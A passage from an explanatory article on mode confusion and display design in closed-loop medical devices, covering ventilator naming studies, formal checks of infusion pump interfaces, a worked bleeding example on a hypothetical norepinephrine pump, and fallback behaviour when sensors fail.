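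| Ventilator | Tasks failed | Label for pressure support |
|---|---|---|
| Monnal T60 | 10.9% | PSV |
| Hamilton-T1 | 8.6% | SPONT |
| Oxylog 3000 plus | 4.2% | Spont-CPAP |
| Medumat Transport | 3.0% | CPAP + ASB |

With 680 attempts on each machine, these rates come to about 74 failures on the Monnal and 20 on the Medumat. Trainees failed most often when choosing *pressure support*, a mode that assists breaths the patient starts. According to the paper's results section, this task accounted for 42% of the Monnal's failures, which would mean that about 31 of the 34 trainees failed it. The discussion section instead gives 42% as the share of all errors, so the exact figure is uncertain. All the trainees knew what pressure support was, but they couldn't match it to the names on the screens.

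Of the four ventilators, only the Monnal used the name that fits the international standard, "PSV". Most trainees instead chose CPAP, a name similar to those on the Oxylog and the Medumat. The researchers didn't tell trainees whether they had succeeded at a task, and they suspect that some carried a mistaken idea from one machine to the next. A standard name helps users only once most makers have adopted it, and until then the first maker to adopt it may look worse in a comparison.

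The eye tracking also showed that some controls had unexpected double functions. On the Monnal and the Hamilton, trainees could limit peak airway pressure only by changing the upper limit of the pressure alarm. They took about 44 seconds on average to look at the right control on these two machines, compared with about two seconds on the others. When they tried to switch off the Monnal, they saw a message to press "the button". Most expected this to mean the power button, but it meant the rotary knob.

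The overall failure rates include failures unrelated to mode confusion. On the Hamilton, for example, 52% of failures came from connecting the hoses. The trainees worked in a quiet room with help at hand, and Schmutz and colleagues expect more failures in real transport. Twenty-four of the trainees had used the Oxylog before, which may have improved its results. The study tested whether trainees could select a mode on request, but not whether they could notice which mode was already active, which a nurse supervising a closed-loop device has to do more often.

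There is similar evidence for infusion pumps. In *Usability, workload, and error rates across four IV smart pumps*, newly qualified nurses programmed pumps from four product lines. They made no observed errors on the Ivenix, and the pattern of errors on the others suggested that the interface layout didn't match what the nurses expected. Since the same nurses used all four pumps, differences in their skill can't explain the result.

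### Design choices and what they cost

The surest way to prevent confusion between two modes is to remove one of them. The invented pump would not need Hold if it switched to Manual at the last rate when it lost the signal. But a nurse who found the pump in Manual would then not know whether a colleague had chosen the rate or the pump had kept it after losing the signal. This matters because a colleague's choice reflects a recent judgement of the patient. Keeping Hold is therefore reasonable, provided the screen makes it obvious when the pump is in that mode. A mode that exists only because a few customers asked for it is harder to justify.

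A mode that stays on until someone changes it needs a permanent label. Woods and colleagues compare a computer screen to a keyhole, since it shows only a small part of the available data at once. If the mode appears only on a status page, the nurse has to suspect a problem before looking for it. A permanent label avoids this but takes up space on a small screen, and people may stop noticing something that is always there. It helps if the label is large and sits next to the number nurses check most often, which on this pump is probably the infusion rate.

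A mode's label should describe what the device will do. "SPONT" means that the patient is breathing spontaneously, but it doesn't describe what help the ventilator gives. On the invented pump, "ADJUSTING RATE TO HOLD 70" is more informative than "AUTO". Descriptive labels are longer and harder to translate, and they can become false. Once the pump reaches its maximum rate, it can't raise the rate any further if the pressure falls, so "ADJUSTING" is no longer true even though the mode hasn't changed. The designer has to change the label at that point or choose words that stay true.

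Giving each mode its own layout makes modes easier to tell apart at a glance, but a nurse who has learned to find the infusion rate at the top left will lose time, or read the wrong number, if it moves. A sensible compromise is to keep the rate and the pressure in the same place in every mode and change one large element around them, such as a broad band that shows the mode's name. Changing only the band's colour is not enough, since some staff can't distinguish the colours.

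Buttons involve a similar trade-off. Schmutz and colleagues recommend separate, clearly labelled physical keys for functions that are fundamental to patient safety, but each key makes the device larger, so most functions will still have to share. The screen can show what a shared key currently does beside it, for example "target +1" or "rate +1", and can show why a key does nothing. The pump in the dexmedetomidine overdose could also have required the user to choose the unit, "per hour" or "per minute", every time, with no default. Preventing an error by a factor of 60 is worth an extra key press on every infusion, though people may come to press it without thinking.

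Adopting standard vocabulary is hardest for the individual manufacturer, which has to retrain its existing customers, but it benefits everyone else. For ventilators, the international standard ISO 19223 has set out common terms since 2019. For some years after a manufacturer switches, hospitals will own machines with both sets of names. During that time, it may help to show the old name in small type under the new one.

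### Searching for confusion before anyone uses the device

A careful designer can check a device with three modes and a few buttons for confusing combinations by hand, but real devices have far too many combinations for this. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who worked mainly on aircraft autopilots, developed a systematic way to search for them. The analyst starts with a model of the device, a model of what the user can work out from the display and training, and a list of the differences that matter for the user's task. The analyst then runs the two models side by side and looks for any combination in which the device's behaviour differs from what the user believes in one of the listed ways.

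The device model is a set of *states*, here the modes, and *transitions*, the changes that each event causes. The model for the invented pump fits in a small table. In this version, when the signal returns, the pump stays in Hold until someone presses Automatic.

| Event | In Automatic | In Hold | In Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial signal fails | Goes to Hold | Stays | Stays |
| Arterial signal returns | Does not arise | Stays | Stays |
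| Nurse presses Automatic, signal clean | Stays | Goes to Automatic | Goes to Automatic |
| Nurse presses Manual | Goes to Manual | Goes to Manual | Stays |
| Pressure falls | Raises the rate | Keeps the rate | Keeps the rate |
| Nurse presses the up arrow | Raises the target | Does nothing | Raises the rate |

Suppose a designer gives the pump only two labels. It displays "RUNNING" in both Automatic and Hold, because the syringe is moving in both, and "MANUAL" in Manual. The nurse's model of the pump therefore has only two states. When pressure falls, the nurse expects the pump to raise the rate if the label is "RUNNING", because it has done so every time until now, and expects to raise it themselves if the label is "MANUAL".

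The search starts with the pump in Automatic and the nurse rightly believing that it will correct the pressure. The analyst applies every possible event, writes down each new combination of mode and belief, and repeats this until no new ones appear. Pressing Manual puts the pump in Manual and the screen reads "MANUAL", so the nurse is still right. But when the arterial signal fails, the pump goes to Hold while the screen still reads "RUNNING", so the nurse's belief doesn't change. If the pressure now falls, the nurse expects a higher rate, but the pump keeps the old one.

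The search produces a *counterexample*, which is a sequence of events that leads to the problem. In one counterexample, a clot blocks the arterial line, a colleague flushes it, the signal returns, and the pressure drops to 58 mmHg. The nurse sees a good signal, a low pressure and the word "RUNNING", and waits for a correction that the device will not make.

Better training can't repair this display. If $d(q)$ is what the screen shows in mode $q$, and $a(q)$ is what the nurse has to do in that mode when the pressure falls, then a nurse who has only the screen to go on can always act correctly only if

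$$d(q_1) = d(q_2) \;\Rightarrow\; a(q_1) = a(q_2)$$

for every pair of modes that the pump can reach. In words, two modes may share a display only if they need the same action. Automatic and Hold share "RUNNING", but one calls for waiting and the other for a new rate. A nurse who has learned that "RUNNING" can mean either is better informed but still can't tell which it is.

Showing "SIGNAL LOST" for ten seconds when the pump enters Hold fixes the problem only for a nurse who is watching at the time. A nurse who comes back a minute later sees only "RUNNING". The search therefore has to include a user who can arrive at any moment and knows only what the current screen shows, and the check fails again when that user is added to the model.

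The designer might then relabel Automatic as "ADJUSTING" and use "RATE FIXED" for both Hold and Manual. These labels satisfy the rule when pressure falls, because the nurse has to set a new rate in both Hold and Manual. But they must satisfy it for every event that matters to the task, including the nurse's own key presses. The up arrow raises the rate in Manual but does nothing in Hold, so a nurse who sees "RATE FIXED" can't predict what the key will do. The designer can either make the arrow work in Hold or use a third label. With "ADJUSTING", "HOLD" and "MANUAL", each label corresponds to one mode, and the search finds no mismatch for any event in the table.

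The same rule shows which labels are unnecessary. If the software has one internal state for a clotted line and another for an unplugged cable, the two can share a label because the pump handles the dose identically in both. The nurse still needs to know the reason, but that can go in a message.

### Checks on real pumps, and what they miss

Harrison and colleagues applied a related check to the Alaris GP. They compared the pump's modes directly with its display, without building a separate model of the user's beliefs. They had no access to the pump's code, so they built their model from the manuals, simulations and the pump itself, and compared the model's behaviour with the pump's. Even with infusion values reduced to whole numbers from 0 to 7, a laptop needed about 90 minutes to check one set of properties. For a more detailed model, they used a theorem prover, software that constructs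 logical proofs with some human guidance.

One of the analysts' requirements was that the top line of the screen must change whenever the data-entry mode changes. The proof failed because the top line reads "volume to be infused" in two successive modes. In the first, the up and down keys move through a menu of standard bag sizes, and in the second they change the volume directly. The analysts judged that the rest of the screen looked different enough to prevent confusion, and excluded the case. The prover then found a similar pair, which they excluded for the same reason, and after that the proof succeeded. It therefore doesn't cover these two mode changes, which are the most open to doubt. The analysts' judgement may well be right, but the paper reports no test of it with nurses.

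The check also found that the "ok" key behaves inconsistently. Normally, pressing it stores the value on the screen, but in the mode for entering a volume and a time, pressing it after entering the volume stores nothing until the user has also entered the time. Another failure came from the up and down keys, which change the rate by 0.1 below 100 and by 1 from 100 upwards. A user who pressed up once at 99.9 and then down once to undo it ended at 99. People testing the pump by hand could easily miss this second problem because it happens only at certain values. Later versions of the pump's software fixed it.

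Another kind of check starts from the user's tasks. Harrison and colleagues describe how Bolton and Bass modelled the correct way to stop an infusion or enter a volume on a Baxter pump, and also searched for sequences in which a user could go wrong. This covers slips such as a missed step, which a comparison of modes and labels doesn't. All such methods rely on simplified models, though. In their review *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu describe the proofs as applying to an "appropriately scaled" model of the system, so the proofs won't reveal a fault in anything the analyst left out.

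A proof may also rest on an assumption about how people work. The Alaris pump met a requirement that changing the infusion rate should take at least two steps, but only if the clinician always locked the rate before starting. The pump displays a reminder to do so, and Harrison and colleagues advise checking in the hospital whether nurses on a busy ward follow it.

The check also doesn't test whether people understand a label. The repaired display of the invented pump passed with the word "HOLD" because "HOLD" differs from "ADJUSTING" and "MANUAL". But on a pump that controls blood pressure, a nurse could easily take "HOLD" to mean that the pump is holding the pressure. On the Alaris GP, "holding" means that the infusion has paused, so a nurse used to that pump might conclude that the patient is getting no norepinephrine and start some from another syringe. "RATE FIXED, NOT ADJUSTING" would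 be safer on the screen, even if the engineers keep calling the mode Hold.

The model's most basic assumption is that the nurse reads the label. Many of the nurses Iacovides and colleagues interviewed ignored most of the symbols on their pump and trusted it to sound an alarm if something was wrong. There was one symbol that none of them could explain, and a nurse who had mistaken a pressure symbol for the rate said, "we don't usually pay attention to all that". A formal model would count each symbol as information the user has. Finding out which symbols nurses actually use requires tests with nurses at a working pump.

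## Showing what the device is delivering and how near it is to its limits

A nurse may know that the hypothetical pump is in Automatic and still not see that the patient is getting worse, for example when the patient is bleeding but blood pressure stays steady. The FDA warns manufacturers that a closed-loop device can hide this kind of deterioration because staff no longer hear the alarm or make the repeated dose changes that would otherwise alert them.

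Real controllers hold pressure steadily enough for this to matter. *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018* describes how Rinehart and coworkers tested a vasopressor controller, also with a target of 70 mmHg, on 250 simulated cases. The pressure averaged 70.3 mmHg in stable conditions and 70.5 mmHg in unstable ones, so clinicians could not tell from the average which patients were unstable. The time spent within 5 mmHg of the target fell from 99.5% in stable conditions to 88.6% in unstable ones, but a nurse glancing at the monitor would usually have seen a pressure in range under both conditions.

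Trials in patients had similar results. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) pooled randomised comparisons of closed-loop and manual control. Closed-loop control raised the share of time that blood pressure was in the target range by about 34 percentage points and cut the share of time that it was low by about 18 points. This is probably good for patients, though the review found no difference in adverse events among its 215 participants, and most of the trials lasted only a few hours. Less time at low pressure also means fewer low-pressure alarms to bring staff to the bed. None of the pooled outcomes measured whether staff noticed a patient getting worse.

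### Bleeding at a steady 70 mmHg

Suppose the patient on the invented pump starts to bleed slowly into the abdomen at 14:00. The pump is delivering 6 mL/h of norepinephrine and can deliver at most 24 mL/h. The monitor sounds an alarm if the mean pressure falls below 60 mmHg. To hold the pressure, the pump has to raise the rate steadily, by 6 mL/h every half hour.

| Time | Mean pressure (mmHg) | Rate (mL/h) | Drug given since 14:00 (mL) | Room below maximum (mL/h) | Time at maximum |
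|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 70 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 14:30 | 70 | 12 | 4.5 | 12 | 0 |
| 15:00 | 70 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 15:30 | 70 | 24 | 22.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 15:50 | 59 | 24 | 30.5 | 0 | 20 min |

The pressure alarm sounds at 15:50, after 110 minutes of bleeding, when the pump can't raise its rate any further. The heart rate would probably have risen earlier, since the pump doesn't control it. But some heart drugs prevent that rise, and a fast heart rate has many other causes in intensive care.

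Keeping blood pressure steady with a vasopressor does not treat the bleeding. According to *Development of a vasopressor control module for testing hemorrhagic shock resuscitation controllers*, successful treatment depends on quickly controlling the source of the bleeding and then replacing the lost volume, and too much vasopressor can harm the kidneys and heart. If nobody notices the infusion rate rising, the patient receives more and more of the drug while waiting for a surgeon or a transfusion.

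At 15:00, the rate is 18 mL/h, three times its starting value of 6 mL/h an hour earlier. A physician who comes to the bed then can't see this increase from the pressure or a graph of it, and can recognize it from the current rate only by remembering the earlier one. A graph of the rate makes the increase easy to see, and would have shown that the rate had doubled by 14:30, 80 minutes before the alarm.

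The total dose responds more slowly than the rate. By 15:00 the rate has tripled, but the patient has received 12 mL since the bleeding began, only twice the usual amount for an hour. If the pump counts from the start of treatment two days earlier, the total has risen from 288 to 300 mL, which is easy to miss. An hourly total works better, and it also shows the physician how much drug the patient has received, which is hard to judge from a graph.

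The distance from the maximum shows how much longer the pump can keep the pressure up. With $u$ for the present rate and $u_{\max}$ for the maximum, and the rate climbing by 12 mL/h each hour, the time left is

$$t_{\text{limit}} = \frac{u_{\max} - u}{\Delta u / \Delta t} = \frac{24 - 18}{12} = 0.5 \text{ hours}$$

This estimate is unstable when the rate fluctuates, so the pump should probably show it only during a sustained rise. The distance to the maximum also depends on the maximum someone chose. If it were 60 mL/h, the same pump at 15:00 would have 70% of its range unused and seem well below its limit.

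The time spent at the maximum gives no early warning, because it stays at zero until 15:30. Clinicians can use it to distinguish a pump that reaches its maximum for a few seconds, perhaps after a nurse turns the patient, from one that has been there for ten minutes while the pressure falls.

If a graph's vertical axis rescales to fit the data, a rise from 6 to 18 can look the same as a rise from 6 to 7. On a graph 10 cm wide that covers 72 hours, the last hour takes up only 1.4 mm. The invented pump could avoid both problems by graphing the last few hours on a fixed scale, with a line across the top at 24 mL/h, so that clinicians could see both the rise and the remaining room. Placing the pressure graph directly above, on the same time axis, would help them see that the steady pressure depends on the rising rate.

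A rising rate gives the staff a reason to examine the patient while there is still time. None of these displays identifies bleeding as the cause, because the rate would also climb if someone gave a sedative that lowers blood pressure.

### What the FDA wants on the screen

The FDA recommends that the user interface let people understand, supervise and program the device in each of its modes, and that designers consider what users already know from similar devices. The guidance names particular facts to communicate, each of which addresses a different misunderstanding, but it doesn't prescribe a layout.

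Clinicians need to see the device's past operating mode as well as its current one, which is all that a permanent mode label shows. If the rate graph is flat at 12 mL/h from 13:00 to 13:40, the patient needed a constant dose if the pump was in Automatic, but the flat line is no evidence of what the patient needed if the pump was in Hold. Shading the graph by mode would keep clinicians from confusing the two.

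In its guidance, the agency also asks for a display of current and past treatment delivery, citing oscillation as well as hidden deterioration as reasons. A pump might swing between 4 and 20 mL/h every few minutes while blood pressure stays near its target, and a nurse who saw only a current rate of 12 mL/h would have no reason to suspect a problem. Felippe and colleagues point out that a device can be unstable in this way and still keep pressure in the target range for a high proportion of the time. An early controller for the vasopressor phenylephrine could only infuse at one fixed rate or stop, so its delivery oscillated by design, yet 94.6% of pressure readings were within 20% of the target.

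The device should also indicate when it is approaching its safe operating limits or can no longer control the measurement. The agency's example is a rate that has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. By then, the hypothetical patient's pressure is already falling, so designers should show how far the rate is from its maximum well before that point.

A device can have several limits, and a bar showing the maximum rate covers only one. The guidance suggests limits on the highest and lowest delivery, on the total over time (including drug that the body has not yet responded to) and on how fast delivery can change. If the software lets the invented pump no more than double its rate in 12 minutes, a sudden bleed could leave the patient with a blood pressure of 58 while the pump runs at 12 mL/h, half its maximum, and can't speed up for several minutes. If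 pain drives the pressure up to 95, the pump reaches its lower limit when it stops the norepinephrine, and it can't do anything more to bring the pressure down. The screen should name the limit that applies, for example "AT MAXIMUM RATE" or "STOPPED, PRESSURE STILL HIGH".

### How INTELLiVENT-ASV shows its decisions

INTELLiVENT-ASV is a closed-loop mode on ventilators from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical, whose website says the mode turns the user "from a knob-turner into a supervisor". According to the company's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2024), the clinician enters the patient's height, sex and any special condition, such as a brain injury. The clinician also reviews the target ranges for blood oxygen saturation, which a sensor estimates through the skin, and for the carbon dioxide at the end of each exhaled breath. Two controllers then adjust the ventilator.

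The ventilation controller changes how much air the patient receives per minute. If the patient makes no effort to breathe, it responds to the carbon dioxide level, giving more air when the level is too high. Once the patient has triggered five breaths in a row, it switches to responding to the patient's breathing rate, provided carbon dioxide is not above its upper limit. It then gives more support if the patient breathes too fast, which can be a sign of tiring. For a patient with a brain injury, it always uses the carbon dioxide level. The screen greys out whichever measurement the controller isn't using, so the clinician can tell which one the changes are based on.

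The oxygenation controller adjusts the percentage of oxygen and the *positive end-expiratory pressure* (PEEP), which keeps the lungs partly open between breaths. If saturation falls into an emergency zone, the controller immediately sets oxygen to 100%. *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation*, a randomised crossover trial, describes the automated mode as adjusting settings breath by breath, too often for a clinician to follow each change.

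The display includes a map that plots treatment against result, with saturation on the horizontal axis and PEEP on the vertical. A yellow cross marks the patient, and a shaded zone marks the target. If the lungs get worse and the controller compensates with more PEEP, the cross moves up but not sideways. This is the same problem as bleeding at 70 mmHg, but here the clinician can see it. Lines on the map mark the highest and lowest PEEP the controller may use, so the clinician can also see how close it is to either limit.

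However, a rise in oxygen alone doesn't move the cross on this map. To see that change, the user has to switch to a second map, which plots oxygen against PEEP. A simplified view, the "horizon", shows saturation against its target and alarm limits but leaves out PEEP. In that view, the cross stays in the same place while the patient needs more and more support. The user swipes between these views, so what a nurse can see at a glance depends on which one the last person left open.

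Smaller symbols show what each controller is doing. Arrows show whether treatment is going up or down, and a countdown shows the time until the next change, so a nurse who is watching can anticipate it. Blue comets circle each automatic control, clockwise after an increase and counterclockwise after a decrease, and move faster when the change is recent. A red circle means the controller has frozen, for example because a sensor has failed. These symbols show the direction and timing of a change, but not how far treatment has moved since the morning.

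The ventilator has trend graphs that show saturation, PEEP and oxygen together over periods of 1 to 72 hours. The clinician can also choose an oxygen level above which the ventilator displays a message. This setting doesn't change how much oxygen the ventilator delivers. If the level were set at 50%, a patient who needed 60% oxygen would trigger the message even if their saturation was normal.

In one case, the controller's settings followed the course of a patient's illness. *Usefulness of INTELLiVENT-ASV for postoperative ventilator-associated pneumonia* reports that as the patient's lungs got worse, the ventilator gradually raised PEEP and oxygen together until oxygen reached 60%. When the lungs recovered, it lowered oxygen markedly, then gradually lowered PEEP once oxygen had reached 30%. A display could have shown staff this pattern, though a single case can't establish that they would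 notice such a change in time.

### Where nurses look

In *Differing Visual Behavior Between Inexperienced and Experienced Critical Care Nurses*, Buehler, Herling and colleagues (2021) recorded where 28 intensive care nurses at the University Hospital Zurich looked while using INTELLiVENT-ASV. Each nurse wore eye-tracking glasses for about an hour while caring for a real patient. Twelve had used the mode for less than a year and sixteen for longer. The researchers didn't tell them the purpose of the study or give them any special task.

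The researchers divided the ventilator's screen into five areas. Three were conventional displays of the settings, the numerical readings, and the curves of pressure, volume and flow. The other two were the closed-loop panels for oxygenation and ventilation. The nurses spent about 13% of the time looking at the ventilator. Within that time, they looked longest at the settings, then at the numerical readings. They looked little at the closed-loop panels and least at the curves. Experienced nurses looked at the oxygenation panel for longer than inexperienced ones. They also tended to look longer at the ventilation panel, but that difference was not statistically significant.

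The nurses may have been supervising the wrong things for oxygen, because a hidden deterioration would appear in the oxygen and PEEP readings, which were in the researchers' oxygenation area. But the conventional numbers included the volume of air per minute, which the ventilation controller changes, so a nurse reading them could still follow part of what the device was doing. The study had no comparison with a conventional mode, and no patient had an emergency during the recordings, so it can't show whether any nurse would have missed a deterioration.

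A short look does not prove poor understanding either. Roche (2022), in *Visual Attention of Anesthesia Providers in Simulated Anesthesia Emergencies*, found that teams who handled a simulated emergency better spent less time looking at the patient monitor. Experienced nurses in Zurich looked at the oxygenation panel longer, perhaps because they knew it was important or because they were more at ease with it. Inexperienced nurses reported more fear of making mistakes with the mode and were less sure that they knew enough to use it.

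Buehler and colleagues recommend ongoing training, especially for inexperienced staff. The result also suggests a change to the screen. If nurses look first at the settings and numbers, designers can show the controller's changes there, for instance by writing "60%, was 35% at 08:00" beside the oxygen setting. Nurses wouldn't have to learn a new habit to see the changes, but the extra text would add to an already crowded screen.

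### When the device controls the drug level itself

The GE anaesthesia machine described earlier raises a milder form of the problem. According to *Closed loop control of end tidal anesthetic concentration*, the anaesthetist sets targets for exhaled anaesthetic and oxygen. To reach these quickly while wasting as little anaesthetic as possible, the machine adjusts the flow of fresh gas and the *vaporizer*, which adds anaesthetic to the gas. The paper includes a photograph of the screen with automatic control switched on. GE introduced the system in Europe in 2010, and the FDA approved it in 2022.

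The machine holds the concentration of a drug steady rather than a vital sign, so if the patient starts to bleed, the blood pressure still falls and the pressure alarm still works. But steady control could hide a fault in the delivery. If the breathing circuit leaks, for example, the exhaled concentration might stay on target only because the machine keeps adding more gas and anaesthetic. The screen therefore needs to show the flow and the vaporizer's output as well as the targets and measured concentrations. In general, a designer can identify which warning signs depend on the measurement that the device holds steady, and make sure the screen shows the treatment that affects each one.

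### Numbers, pictures and sound

Numbers are exact and familiar to clinicians, but each one needs separate attention. *Human-centered visualization technologies for patient monitoring are the future* (Gasciauskaite, Lunkiewicz and colleagues, 2023) reviews displays that combine many measurements in one picture. The best studied is an animated patient avatar that shows vital signs through shape, colour and movement. For example, it breathes out a larger cloud when exhaled carbon dioxide is high. The review is openly enthusiastic and comes from the Zurich hospital that developed the avatar, which Philips now sells.

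The avatar still performs well when clinicians take only a quick look. In one computer-based test, 32 participants took in nine vital signs with the avatar and five with a conventional monitor in the same time. In another, 38 anaesthetists using only peripheral vision correctly spotted 12 changes with the avatar and 3 without it in the first scenario. In full-scale simulations with 52 teams, those using the avatar were also more likely to name the cause of an emergency aloud.

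Roche analysed eye-tracking recordings from what appear to be the same simulations. The teams looked at the monitor for a median of about 30 seconds in ten minutes, with no significant difference between the avatar and conventional displays. When the two displays were shown side by side, people looked at the conventional one for about 24 seconds and the avatar for about 7. Roche suggests that they may have understood the avatar quickly and then checked the exact values. They may also have preferred the display they knew, since all of them were using the avatar for the first time. Either way, it seems wise to keep the numbers on the screen.

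Newer avatar studies continue to test how people read vital signs. *Avatar-based versus conventional patient monitoring with distant vision* (Milovanovic, Braun and colleagues, 2024) compared avatar and conventional displays seen from a distance, which is closer to how a nurse at another bed would see them. *Using a Wearable-Based Animated Patient Avatar to Improve Patients' Perception* (Köhler, Ebensperger and colleagues, 2026) studied how patients themselves understood an avatar based on data from wearable sensors.

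Sound can inform clinicians who aren't looking at the display. A pulse oximeter beeps with each heartbeat, and the pitch falls as oxygen saturation falls. In a review reported by MedTech Intelligence, Penelope Sanderson and colleagues found that the tone helps clinicians judge changes over time but is less effective at conveying the actual level. Below 90%, clinicians systematically underestimated how far saturation had dropped. Loeb, Brecknell and Sanderson note in *The Sounds of Desaturation*, their survey of 21 oximeters from eight brands, that manufacturers haven't standardised the tones. Experience with one device may therefore not carry over to another.

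Adding other qualities to a pulse oximeter's sound can make the patient's oxygen level clearer. *Evaluation of an enhanced pulse oximeter auditory display* (Paterson, Sanderson and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator study in which 20 experienced anaesthetists supervised an actor playing a junior colleague while paperwork and interruptions distracted them. The enhanced sound used a tremble and a change in brightness to mark the low and critical oxygen ranges.

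| Measure | Standard tone with alarm | Enhanced tone |
|---|---|---|
| Changes into or out of the target range detected | 73.2% | 100% |
| Time to detect them | 27.4 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| New range identified correctly | 57.1% | 100% |

The researchers hid the saturation number, so the benefit would probably be smaller where people can see it on a screen. The benefit is also likely to be smaller in intensive care, where staff often switch off the tone to reduce noise.

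The avatar and tone studies all tested patient monitoring. Buehler and colleagues studied an automated device's screen, but not whether it helped anyone detect a problem. The pooled vasopressor trials tested how well the controller held the pressure, not how its display worked. The case for graphing the delivered rate therefore rests more on reasoning like the bleeding example than on a trial.

To reveal a problem with a closed-loop device, a picture or sound has to represent the treatment as well as the patient. A better picture of the patient alone wouldn't necessarily help, and could even make things worse. At 15:00, an avatar of the bleeding patient would show a normal blood pressure. Similarly, a ventilator can raise oxygen from 30% to 60% while the oximeter's tone stays at the same reassuring pitch.

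A visual display of this could be fairly simple, such as a syringe beside the avatar that changes colour as the rate nears its maximum. Sound is harder, because a patient may have many infusions and nobody could tell them apart if each had a continuous tone. A tone only for the closed-loop pump might work, but clinicians would have to pick it out from the sounds of the oximeter, the ventilator and the next bed.

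## Passing control between device and clinician

A nurse who sees the infusion rate rising on the screen may step in, but then takes over a treatment that the pump has been adjusting for hours. Control returns to the pump when someone switches the automation on again. Either transfer can go wrong when information is missing. The nurse may not know how much of the drug the patient has received, and the pump has no record of what staff gave from another syringe.

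### Starting and ending automatic control

The FDA allows an automated mode to get its initial information from the user, other equipment or the device itself. It makes sense to ask people only for what no machine can supply, because each extra question makes hurried answers more likely. The hypothetical pump can check the arterial signal and read the drug's strength from a barcode, but someone has to enter the target.

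Stricter entrance criteria aren't always safer. If the pump could not start until the pressure was within 15 mmHg of the target, it would exclude the unstable patients staff most want help with. A better rule might let it start at any pressure, provided the signal is good and the clinician confirms the starting rate.

The designer also has to decide what ends Automatic mode. Losing the pressure signal has to end it, because the controller needs that signal to set the rate. Reaching the maximum rate doesn't have to end it. The pump can still lower the rate if the pressure recovers, so it should warn the staff and stay in Automatic.

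Some cars end automated driving when the driver stops paying attention. Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, and some described this. It would be a poor rule for a pump, because if nobody has touched the screen for an hour, the clinician may not be in the room to take over when automatic control ends.

### Hold, preset rate or stop

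When automatic control ends on its own, the device can hold the last rate, change to a preset rate or stop until a person arrives. The choice depends on whether too much or too little treatment would hurt the patient sooner. The examples below are based on how the treatments generally work, and clinicians would have to make the choice for a real device.

| Treatment and patient | Danger of too much | Danger of too little | Fallback that usually fits |
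|---|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine, patient in shock | Very high pressure, poor blood flow to fingers and gut | Pressure collapses within minutes | Hold a recent rate |
| Propofol, patient breathing unaided | Breathing stops | Patient wakes and is uncomfortable | Stop |
| Propofol, paralysed patient during surgery | Low blood pressure | Patient may be awake and unable to move | Hold a recent rate |
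| Insulin, type 1 diabetes | Dangerously low blood sugar | Sugar and acids build up over hours | Preset background rate |
| Oxygen, adult on a ventilator | Little harm in the first minutes | Organ damage within minutes | Hold, or a preset higher level |

Propofol appears twice with opposite fallbacks, so a designer can't assign each drug a single fallback. A propofol pump would also need data on whether a ventilator is breathing for the patient, so ventilation status becomes an entrance criterion.

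Holding the last rate can be a problem because the fault may already have changed it. Suppose a clot slowly blocks the arterial line on the example pump. The reading falls from 70 to 55 mmHg over a few minutes while the true pressure stays at 70, and the pump raises the norepinephrine from 12 to 20 mL/h. If the signal then fails completely, holding the last rate would keep the patient on 20 mL/h, a rate set in response to a false reading.

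The pump could instead return to its median rate from the ten minutes before the signal began to deteriorate, which here is 12 mL/h. Even when a patient's needs really are rising, this median stays close to the current rate. In the earlier bleeding example, where the rate climbed by 12 mL/h each hour, it would lag by only about 1 mL/h.

Holding the *rate* is different from holding the last *pressure reading*, which Felippe and colleagues consider acceptable only for very short interruptions. If the controller keeps using a last reading of 66 mmHg, it calculates the same 4 mmHg error each time, so its integral term keeps growing and the rate climbs for as long as the line is off.

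In the FDA's example, a drug pump that loses its sensor continues at a preset rate. This suits treatments with a known background need, such as insulin in type 1 diabetes, but norepinephrine needs vary too much for a factory setting. A preset of 8 mL/h would double the dose of a patient on 4 mL/h and halve the dose of a patient on 16 mL/h. A physician could choose a preset for each patient in the morning, but it might be wrong by the evening.

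A fallback is safe only for a limited time. For example, a recovering patient needs less norepinephrine each hour, so a held rate slowly becomes an overdose. The fallback has to stay safe for at least as long as staff need to notice, reach the bed and act. The FDA also says that a device in fallback should not impede the user from taking over, so the Manual button on the invented pump should work from every screen, without a password or any questions first.

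### The arterial line fails at 02:14

Suppose two nurses turn the patient at 02:14, while the hypothetical pump is in Automatic at 12 mL/h. Within a second, the pressure reading drops from 71 to 2 mmHg and the pulse disappears from the trace. A controller that accepted this reading would raise the norepinephrine rate towards its maximum. To prevent this kind of error, Felippe and colleagues include checks on the range and slope of readings in their minimum requirements. These checks would reject the reading of 2 mmHg.

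The pump still can't determine the cause. The cable may have come out of the monitor, or the tubing may have come apart, in which case the patient is bleeding from an artery. Cardiac arrest also produces a low pressure with no pulse. A message that read "ARTERIAL LINE DISCONNECTED" would be a guess, and a wrong guess could send the nurse to the cable while the patient was in cardiac arrest. The message should report only that the pressure is missing and direct the nurse to the patient first.

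| What the nurse needs | Text on the invented pump |
|---|---|
| What happened | 02:14 NO VALID ARTERIAL PRESSURE. Check patient first, then tubing and cable. |
| Present mode | RATE FIXED, NOT ADJUSTING |
| Dose given | Now 12 mL/h. Last hour 11 mL. |
| Recent pressures | 01:45: 72. 02:00: 69. 02:13: 71 (last valid). |
| What to do | Measure pressure with arm cuff. To change the dose, press MANUAL. To restart automatic control, restore the signal and press AUTOMATIC. |

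This covers what the FDA wants the user to have after such a failure: the amount of drug delivered in automatic mode, the history of vital signs, the reason for the change and how to resolve it. The last hour's total of 11 mL is a little below the current rate of 12 mL/h, so the patient's needs have risen only slightly.

The recent pressures affect what the nurse does next. If they were steady at about 70, there is probably time to repair the line. If they fell from 70 to 64 to 58, the patient was already deteriorating when the signal failed, and the nurse should measure the pressure and adjust the dose before looking for a loose cable.

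The message is long for someone at a bedside in the middle of the night, so the first two lines can be large enough to read from the door, with the rest in smaller type below. The pump could also have the monitor start a cuff measurement immediately and display the result. Felippe and colleagues suggest the cuff as a backup source of readings. On the invented pump, the nurse would see the cuff readings, but the pump would not use them to adjust the dose, because a reading every few minutes is too sparse for a controller tuned to a continuous signal.

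### Questions before automatic control resumes

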